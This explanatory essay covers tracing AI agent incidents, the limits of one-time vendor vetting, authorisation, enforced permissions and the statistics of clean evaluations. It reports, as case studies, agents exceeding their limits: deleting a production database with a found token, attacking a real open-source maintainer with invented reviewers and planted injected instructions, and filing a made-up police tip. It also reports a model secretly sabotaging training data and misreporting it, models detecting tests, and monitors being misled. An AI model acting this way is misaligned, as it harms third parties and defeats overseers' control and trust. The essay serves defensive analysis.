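# Traceability of AI vendor models and agents: why one-time vetting does not prevent unauthorised actions, and what records let an incident be traced

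## What a buyer checks and what it then runs

AI traceability is the ability to work back from something an AI system did to the model behind it, the settings it ran under and the people who deployed it. It matters more now that companies run AI models as agents, which send messages, change records and spend money without a person reading each step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, 24 of which launched or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. It also cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents.

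Most of these companies buy their model, or a product built on it, from a vendor. Vetting consists of the checks made on the model before it goes into use. When an agent later does something nobody wanted, as when one deleted data at the software company PocketOS in 2026, people have to find out what acted, on whose authority and why. The vetting file was finished before the incident, so it does not record what the agent did.

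### From a model to an agent

A model is a trained network that produces text and requests for action. Its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts, determine exactly which model it is. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. A model alone cannot open a file or pay anyone. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, describes a model as a function, "text in, text out", and gives the formula agent = model + harness.

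The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the instructions, runs the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. Usage of the term varies, even within Anthropic. Its *Agent Harness Design* (2026) applies the word to the loop, the tools, the handling of context and the guardrails together. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published a week later, applies it only to the instructions and guardrails, and counts tools and environment as separate parts. The wider sense suits tracing better, because the software that runs an action is also the natural place to record it.

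A tool call is a model's structured request for software to do something, such as look up an order or delete a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how these calls drive Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

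The prompt comes from several sources. In Codex, OpenAI's server supplies the system message, and the software on the customer's side supplies the tool list and the main instructions. The prompt then describes what the agent may touch, followed by the user's standing instructions, the current folder and finally the request itself. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage a command can do. The sandbox does not cover tools the user connects from elsewhere, which have to enforce their own limits.

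To act on other systems, the harness also needs credentials, which are the keys, passwords or tokens that those systems accept as proof of permission. The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes behaviour, including credentials, tools, the system prompt, the harness, filters, memory and sampling settings.

### One ordinary run

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle its support queue. The agent has two tools, one that reads the orders database and one that issues refunds through a payment company, and the shop has supplied a credential for each. A rule in the harness holds any refund above £100 until a staff member approves it.

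1. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness puts the system prompt, the two tool descriptions and the ticket into one prompt and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns a tool call for the customer's order. The harness runs the query with the shop's database credential and adds the result to the prompt: one kettle, £38, delivered on Tuesday.
3. The model returns another tool call, for a refund of £38 to the card on that order. The sum is under the limit, so the harness asks nobody and sends the request on with the shop's payment credential.
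4. The payment company checks the credential, finds it valid and moves the money. The harness adds the confirmation to the prompt.
5. The model returns a polite message to the customer and no further tool call. The run ends.

Nobody scripted this sequence, and with a different ticket the model might have asked the customer for a photograph or queried the database four times. Small faults can also go unnoticed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a support agent that looks up order histories to give personalised advice. When a query limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead, and the customer may have no way to tell.

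The run leaves evidence in different places. The payment company has a valid credential and an amount, but no record of the ticket, prompt or model behind the payment. Whoever hosts the model received the text of three exchanges, including the harness's report that the refund went through, but cannot check that report against the bank. Only the shop can match the payment to the exchanges, and only if its harness kept a record.

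The shop could instead have put the £100 limit in the system prompt, but then the limit would have depended entirely on the model following it. Anyone reading the log later would need to know which of the two arrangements was in force that day.

### Who supplies the parts

The shop probably built very little of this. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents and extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers to the companies that use the finished products. Coverage is most detailed around the large model providers, because the search started from 36 of them. One firm often fills several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) sets out the shorter list of roles used in the EU's AI Act: the provider of the general-purpose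 model, the provider of the AI system built on it, and the deployer.

For tracing an incident, five roles matter most. What each can see depends on contracts and settings, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own training and test records; prompts and outputs, if customers call its service directly | The weights, its own filters, its part of the prompt |
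| Cloud host | Prompts and outputs that pass through its service, for as long as it keeps them | How the model runs, what the service retains |
| Agent-product vendor | The harness and prompt templates; some part of customers' runs | The harness, default tools, often which model the product calls |
| Deployer | Its own systems, approvals, tool results and whatever logs the product offers | Permissions, credentials, instructions, connected tools |
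| User | The conversation and its visible outcome | The request, and sometimes an approval |

People outside all these contracts have the least information. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the party an agent harms sees its actions but not the account behind them, while the company hosting the model has the account but does not see the actions. The deployer, which the paper calls the operator, controls the tools and software between the two and can rewrite text before the model receives it.

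On Amazon's Bedrock, a service that rents out other companies' models, who keeps a customer's data depends on the model and on terms that can change. Amazon runs its own copies of the models in accounts that the developers cannot enter, so according to AWS's *Data protection* page the developers have no access to logs or customers' prompts. But when Claude Fable 5 arrived there in June 2026, the security analysts at Securosis found that customers could use it only if they agreed to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days. By November the terms had changed. AWS's *Data retention* page now says that AWS itself keeps this material for up to 30 days, may review it and does not pass it to Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing. A shop that switched between these two models would therefore also change whether anyone outside the shop held a copy of what its agent had read.

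Product vendors add another layer between the buyer and the model. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, lets businesses build agents from templates, and its product automatically picks an OpenAI model for them. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither side fully sees the other's part, because HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the model. Agents may also use tools from other suppliers, and *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a tool's definition can become malicious after a buyer has come to trust it.

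According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), companies in the supply chain tend not to pass on what they know about risks, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality. Some risks come only from the way the parts interact, so nobody in the chain could have warned the customer before they switched the system on.

### What vetting consists of

A buyer who vets a model mostly reads the results of tests run by others. Capability tests measure what the model can do, and safety tests measure how it responds to harmful requests or risky situations. The developer runs most of them, sometimes alongside an outside body. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five hacking tests of its own and exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also covers agent settings, including requests for help with fraud or violent attacks. The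 methods are hard to compare. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that each company had its own way of testing agents' resistance to hostile instructions hidden in documents, and that nobody independently verified the results.

Red-teaming is an attempt by testers to make a system misbehave. The testers may be the developer's staff, hired outsiders or other AI systems, and OpenAI used all three on GPT-6 Astra. The buyer usually gets a summary and some rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for instance, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

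Filters are separate classifiers that block or flag certain inputs, outputs or actions. They are part of the product, not a test of it, but they affect test results. The vendor normally runs them, and a deployer can add its own. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's filters screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering before it reached Claude Fable 5. A flagged prompt was either refused or sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a single run could contain the output of two models. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next version's documentation, describes the two products as the same model with and without the added classifiers. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, so two customers can get different refusals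 from the same model.

The developer gathers most of this into a system card, a technical report on how it built, tested and released the model. System cards are long, and the one for Fable 5.1 runs past 200 pages. Some also include findings from the developer's own use of the model. According to the Mythos 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic's internal monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Outsiders can review a card without testing the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how transparent and verifiable that card was.

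The buyer's procurement staff often send the vendor a security questionnaire to fill in. *What Procurement Asks AI Vendors Now* (Torossian, 2026), a short piece on a public-relations site, lists questions about where data is stored, where training data came from, how often the model invents facts, and bias. Vendors often also cite certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For these, outside auditors examine how a company manages information security, but they do not test what an agent will do with a refund tool.

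Vendors rarely publish safety tests of the whole agent. As of December 2025, Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products they examined. For 25 they found no published internal safety results, and for 23 no information on outside testing. They relied on public material, so private tests may exist, but a buyer without special access could not see those either. They warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers "false assurance".

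### The argument in four lines

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists as an open research problem when certification can happen once and when it has to continue, and who may withdraw it. For agents that act through tools and credentials, the case against relying on a single check before use is this:

1. The deployment, not the model, settles whether an action is authorised.
2. Tests sample few situations, and a model may behave differently under test.
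3. What runs later is not exactly what the testers examined.
4. So a pass cannot guarantee later conduct, and the deployer needs records that show what happened.

The conclusion leaves vetting with plenty to do. A bad result is still a good reason not to buy.

### What traceability is, and what people confuse it with

The basic record is the run log, which lists the inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and approvals of one agent run in time order. Lineage is the record of what a model was made from, how it changed and which deployments use it. An audit trail is a protected record that links run logs to lineage, configuration changes and human decisions. With these records, an investigator can attempt attribution, which means establishing which agent, model, configuration and operator produced an action, and what caused it.

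None of this requires explaining the model's internal workings. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse the actions that matter to policy, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, and leave out the model's hidden states. The shop can establish that its agent refunded £38 under a particular configuration without knowing how the network produced that request. Even a perfect explanation of the network would not show whose credential the harness used.

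Preventing harm is also a different job from recording what happened, though the same software may do both. A rule that blocks a £3,800 refund protects the shop at that moment, while a log lets someone check afterwards whether the rule was in force. Security teams can often produce the rule but not the log. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, points out that a policy of minimal access does not prove that the agent had minimal access when the incident occurred.

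Confusing the cause of an error with legal blame for it is the confusion most likely to cost a company money. Suppose the £3,800 refund did go out, and the log shows that the harness misplaced a decimal point. The log identifies the cause, but contracts and law determine whether the shop or the harness vendor bears the loss, and whether either had a duty to keep the log. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the point that an ownership record naming a downstream company as the system's owner does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

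## What makes an agent's action unauthorised

Nobody at the shop would dispute that the £38 refund was authorised. The shop wants customers with broken kettles to get their money back, and the agent had the tool, the credential and the instructions to pay the refund. Authorisation is harder to judge when an action meets only some of these conditions.

What an agent can do depends on the skill of its model, the tools in its harness and the networks it can reach. What its credentials allow depends on the systems at the other end, which accept or refuse each request. Its instructions are the text in the prompt about what to do and what to avoid. And the people responsible would have approved some actions and refused others, if anyone had asked them first. Five possible actions by the shop's agent show how the four come apart:

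| Action | Can the agent do it? | Do its credentials allow it? | What do its instructions say? | Would the manager approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund £38 to the card on the order | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Yes |
| Refund £38 to a different card | Yes | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Refund £150 as two payments of £75, under the £100 limit | Yes | Yes | Nothing about splitting | No |
| Refund a recalled kettle a day after the deadline for refunds | Yes | Yes | Forbidden | Probably |
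| Correct a misspelt address in the orders database | No, its tool only reads | No | Nothing | Yes |

An agent's action is authorised if the people entitled to decide about the affected system, money or data permitted it before the agent took it. They can permit it expressly, or by setting a task that plainly includes it. Any other action is unauthorised, even if every computer involved accepted it.

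A written rule holds until the person who made it changes it, so the late refund for the recalled kettle is unauthorised even if the manager would have agreed to it. What people would have approved matters only where they left no rule, as with the different card. Whether an action is authorised does not depend on its outcome, so the £38 refund for the broken kettle was authorised even if the customer lied and the shop lost the money. One owner cannot give permission on behalf of another, so the shop cannot authorise its agent to read a competitor's email.

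Security engineers often use "authorised" more narrowly, to mean that a system has confirmed that a credential covers a request. In that sense, the payment company "authorised" the refund to the wrong card. Both meanings appear in incident reports, but "authorised" in a log entry usually has the narrow one.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent had wiped the company's production database, the live one behind its customers' businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.

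The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, using a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production data, without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and destroyed the backups too, because Railway stored them on the same volume.

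According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS suffered a 30-hour outage and worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He blamed Railway more than Cursor, while many readers of his post blamed PocketOS for giving an agent critical work.

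The agent could delete the volume, and the token allowed it. It is less clear what the agent's instructions said. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though its purpose surely did. The agent's confession is also weak evidence, because a model's explanation after the event is new output, not a record of what produced the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* gives a similar warning about details that come from the chatbot.

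The agent's deletion of PocketOS's production database and backups was unauthorised because nobody had asked for it and nobody at the company would have agreed to it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the deletion to a misread task. The agent may well have deleted the data by mistake, but it still did not have permission to do so.

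The owners had not realised that the token gave such access, and they had never given it to the agent for this job. A credential is some evidence of permission to use it when a deployer gives it to the agent, but not when the agent comes across it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 did something similar during Anthropic's own testing or internal use, when it found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map directly.

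### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents misused access that staff had deliberately given them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which seven models attempted two cybersecurity challenges over 122 runs. Each challenge was a simulated network in which the agent had to reach a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

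In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It offered malicious code to a public open-source project, invented people to vouch for the code and pressed a real maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The team has found no resulting harm.

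Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) defines unsanctioned actions as those beyond the evaluation's intended scope, and counts 9 affected runs among Mythos 5's 43. The test's designers had mostly not written that scope down. No sandbox had failed, and AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training.

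The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, but AISI could have foreseen the attack without permitting it. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. This may help explain the behaviour, though agents also acted this way in some runs where they had what they needed. An impossible task does not give an agent extra permissions, and the agent should report that the task cannot be done.

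AISI could not have authorised the attack. The maintainer had not agreed to take part, and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. The same applies to the other intrusions that summer. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also broken into another company.

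### The false police tip

The third case involved neither a credential nor an attack. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police but no description of a perpetrator. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, and submitted the form (Hutchinson, 2026, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

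Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but by the company's own account "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model invented a witness but left the name and contact fields blank, so it arguably followed the rule on personal data. The form accepted submissions from anyone, so no credential check could have flagged this one.

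The tip was still unauthorised, because the police invite tips from people who know something about a case, and this sighting was made up. Anthropic evidently agreed, since its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case under forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have". Anthropic tentatively believes that the model was only producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That affects how worrying the model is, but not whether anyone had permitted the tip.

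The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, more than two months after the model had sent it. The police department said it heard about the tip on 7 October and called the delay unacceptable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police during testing* (2026) also mentions, from the same disclosure, that Anthropic's agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them.

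### Instructions planted by an outsider

In all three cases the agent went beyond a task that its operators had set. Outsiders can also redirect an agent by planting text that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a customer's ticket to the shop contains a hidden instruction to refund a different card. The harness puts the ticket into the same prompt as the shop's instructions, and the model may follow either. If it follows the ticket, the harness sends the refund request with the shop's valid credential, and the payment company pays.

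The refund is unauthorised because the customer has no authority over the shop's money. Only text from people entitled to direct the agent counts as an instruction, so the planted line does not count, even though it looks like one. An investigator therefore has to find out who wrote each part of the prompt before deciding what the agent's instructions were.

The shop's agent made the refund and the outsider caused it, but the shop never agreed to it, much as a company never agrees to a forged invoice that its clerk pays. It would be misleading to attribute the refund only to the outsider, since the shop let an agent read strangers' messages and send money in the same run, or only to the agent's error, since that hides the fraud. Investigators can't distinguish fraud from agent error using the payment record alone, because the planted line appears only in the ticket and the prompt. If the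 shop kept neither, it will probably blame the model.

The AISI incident included an attempt of this kind in which the outsider was itself an agent. The agent, which AISI was running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, planted hidden instructions meant for other people's coding agents. If one of them had obeyed, it would have used its owner's credentials to do something that neither its owner nor AISI nor Anthropic had asked for.

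### Why a vendor cannot test for authorisation

Two shops can buy the same model and the same harness. One lets the agent refund up to £100 without approval, and the other requires a manager to approve every refund. If the model returns the same tool call for a £38 refund in both shops, the refund is authorised only in the first. Because the model and its output are identical, no test of the model alone could show which refund was authorised.

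Whether an action is authorised therefore depends on the deployment, not the model. When the vendor runs its tests, the deployer has usually not yet chosen the tools, issued the credentials or written the rules, and may change all of them soon afterwards. The vendor can still test for actions that almost no deployer would permit, such as deceiving strangers or wiping a database unasked. It can also test how well the model keeps to whatever limits the prompt contains. These tests are useful, but they do not cover a particular deployer's rules.

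Tests of single actions also miss the harm that permissions can do in combination. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum about human oversight under the EU's AI Act, gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless alone, but in sequence they amount to stealing data and destroying the original. Remy Wehrung replied that it would be better to ask why anyone granted the three permissions together. Wehrung argued that overseers should make deployers justify every power they delegate, as well as watch what agents do with it. Sirkkavaara answered that nobody outside the company can check such a justification without a record of what the agent did. Both are probably right, and both place the decision about what to permit with the people who deploy the agent.

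### Whether a good model would know the limits

An experienced bookkeeper does not need a written rule against inventing witnesses or deleting the company's records. If a well-trained model likewise inferred the obvious limits and stopped to ask when unsure, a vendor could test for this once and every buyer would benefit. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly describes alignment as a model reliably acting as intended, which includes respecting the limits it has been given.

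In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges that specified a permitted target, and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone else. Some did so rarely or never, with rates of 0% of runs for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 1% for Opus 5. Information about permission can also change what a model does. When Anthropic re-ran Claude Opus 4.7 from recorded points in one of its own incidents, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

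The other models in the AISI study did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver the code in 7% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Mythos 5 in 60%. Some of the low rates are also less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, not because the target was out of bounds. Newer Claude models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is uncertain because its reasoning stated in 89% of its runs that the tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently on a real network.

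A second experiment compared what Mythos 5 concluded about the attack with what it did. On long tasks, the harness replaces old history with a summary to keep the prompt from growing too long. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code in the real incident, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. They also asked it directly about the plan. With about four added facts, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. Even with 16 added facts, it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

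The model could therefore infer the limit when asked, but the inference did not control what it did. Most of the other models tested showed the same gap to a lesser degree. Stating the prohibition plainly worked far better than stating the facts, though it still failed 3 times in 25, a poor record for such an important rule. The sample is small, and the prohibition appeared in a summary, whereas deployers would normally put it in the system prompt. The tests were also cybersecurity challenges, in which the model is told to attack something, so an agent handling refunds may behave better.

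Even a later model that always stopped when it was unsure would need a reason to be unsure. PocketOS's own staff did not know how much access their token gave, and a new rule that a manager announces in a meeting is not in the prompt. A model with good judgement makes fewer mistakes about permission, but it cannot apply a limit that nobody has given it and that its surroundings do not suggest.

### Instructions and enforced permissions

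An instruction works only if the model follows it, while an enforced permission is a software check outside the model that blocks a forbidden tool call whatever the model outputs. The prohibition in the 25 runs was an instruction. The £100 limit in the shop's harness is an enforced permission, so a persuasive ticket can't override it, as long as the code is correct and the agent has no other way to access the money.

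After the July incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked outside testers of its pre-release models to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in bounds. It also asked them to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. An order still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to doubt the rest of what it has read. An investigator can also compare the agent's action with a dated written scope.

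Narrow credentials are the simplest enforced permission. A token that covered only web domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion at Railway, whatever the agent had concluded, and tokens of limited scope are among the changes Crane called for. Keeping credentials out of files the agent can read also helps. But a credential can enforce only distinctions that the receiving system recognises. Railway could have distinguished a domain from a database, but a credential can't restrict an agent to deserved refunds if the payment company can't tell which ones are deserved. The police form needed no credential, so only a limit on the network or on form submissions would have stopped that tip. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring, and AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time.

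Requiring a person's approval before an irreversible step can stop some unauthorised actions that credentials allow. The harness holds the tool call, shows it to a person and runs it only if that person agrees. The approval has to come through a channel the agent cannot use, because a confirmation that only required sending the request twice would not have protected PocketOS. Approvers can also tire of prompts and click through them, or an agent can mislead them, as Mythos 5 tried to do with invented reviewers at the open-source project. Approval based on a false description of an action does not authorise the real action.

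A person cannot read hundreds of tool calls in every run, so some deployers have a second model review the risky ones. Anthropic built a classifier for its own evaluations that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The block is enforced, but the decision to block is a model's judgement and can be wrong. When Anthropic tested two sets of classifiers on its three main cyber-evaluation incidents, the set that ships with Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three, and the set that reviews autonomous actions in its coding product would have stopped two.

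A different kind of monitor, which reads the agent's reasoning after the run, missed the most serious of the three. The agent had written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A reviewer that checks the proposed action against a written scope is less likely to make that error, because it does not have to rely on the agent's account of its environment.

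## What a passed evaluation shows

Suppose a vendor runs a model 1,000 times before release, and it never deceives a stranger or deletes a database unasked. This result does not prove that the buyer's agent will never do these things. It supports a weaker conclusion, which simple arithmetic can quantify.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

If a model's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't affect the chance of failure in another, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. That rules out failure rates above about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

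A thousand clean runs rule out failure rates above 0.3%. If a deployer's agents make 50,000 runs a day, a 0.3% failure rate means 150 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 runs cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate, with 50,000 runs a day |
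|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | About 7,000 a day |
| 100 | 3% | About 1,500 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 a day |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | One or two a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | One every 20 days |

Published tests of agents can be very small. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used 20 runs per model to estimate how often models misbehave in simulated jobs. In one job, the agent works at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that is about to run. Ten of the 12 models never secretly sabotaged the experiment, but each could still have a sabotage rate of up to 14% in that job. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but are too few to rank the models.

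The bound also covers only how often failures happen, not how much harm each one does. The shop could tolerate 150 clumsy emails a day, but PocketOS lost its production database in a single run.

### Similar cases and new situations

Test runs are rarely independent. Suppose the vendor reached 1,000 runs by testing the model 50 times on each of 20 support tickets. If the ticket largely determines whether the model fails, the vendor has in effect tested 20 cases, and up to 14% of tickets could still trigger a failure. Another thousand runs on the same 20 tickets would hardly change that figure.

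Even a large, varied test covers only situations like those in it. In December the shop may face a product recall, a new refund scam and tickets in a language the vendor never tested. A test with no failures on the spring's tickets puts no upper limit on the failure rate in these situations. A vendor can cover more situations by drawing its tests from real use, but deployers and their customers keep finding new uses.

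### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The 3/n rule treats each run as a pass or fail. A test can yield more information if the tester repeats each prompt many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a prompt's elicitation probability, the share of the model's answers to that prompt that show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of one in 500 will usually look safe if the tester tries it only once.

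Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, so researchers studied how the highest failure probability rises as the set of prompts grows, and found that it rises fairly regularly. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴) and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent halves when the set grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will fail once in 10 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in three. In practice, testers can forecast a serious failure before seeing one by fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, after a logarithmic transformation, and extending it.

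Prompts that each look safe can also add up to a large risk. If prompt i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure across all prompts is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). For 100,000 prompts that each fail once in 100,000 tries, the chance is 63%.

The forecasts were reasonably good. Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000. For requests about making dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They also gave a model 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the worst probability was off by 0.05 on average in that test.

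All of this assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the sources differ, and they note that attackers may adjust their prompts to the model. The largest deployment they simulated was about 1,000 times the size of the test, but popular models answer billions of prompts a day. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor predictor of what an agent does with real tools.

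The method is also harder to use on agents, because their runs can take so long. Asking for a short answer 100 times takes little time, but the runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests in 2026 each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Few testers could repeat such runs 100 times for every prompt. The method is most useful for short, common tasks, such as the shop's refunds, where a vendor or deployer already has many realistic examples.

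### Red-teaming reports and filter scores

Red-teamers deliberately search for rare failures. A report that lists 12 failures shows that the model can fail in those ways, but there may be others that the testers missed because they ran out of time, lacked the necessary skill or never thought of the right situation.

Lynch and colleagues revised their simulated jobs until a model did something alarming. In the AI-company job, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data for a training experiment with zeros and reported that the run had gone well. It admitted the change only when the project's fictional leader asked pointed questions. The public transcript shows that this model can behave this way in a simulation. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. But Lynch and colleagues developed the job mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low score for another model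 may only mean that nobody found a version of the job in which it would interfere.

Red-teaming can also overstate risk. Jones and colleagues note that a determined search can find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them. A buyer should therefore read a red-teaming report as a list of failures to guard against, and use other evidence to judge how often they happen.

Filter scores have a related weakness. Vendors usually measure a filter on a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try another. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who works out what the filter reacts to will do better, and will share what worked with others. Similarly, OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's response to one set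 of jailbreaks, and people will write new ones after the release.

The vendor can update the filter, so a block rate measured on one day may not hold later.

### When a model recognises a test

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Models increasingly generate text saying that they may be in a test, and some behave differently when they do.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason before acting. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

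To make their simulated sessions realistic, the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compared the results with real sessions from AISI's own staff. On everyday coding tasks, even the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models found it easier to recognise the sabotage scenarios as simulations. This may be partly unavoidable, because models are often not yet used in the most dangerous situations, so a model that encounters one has good reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues also caution that a model inclined to sabotage might wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

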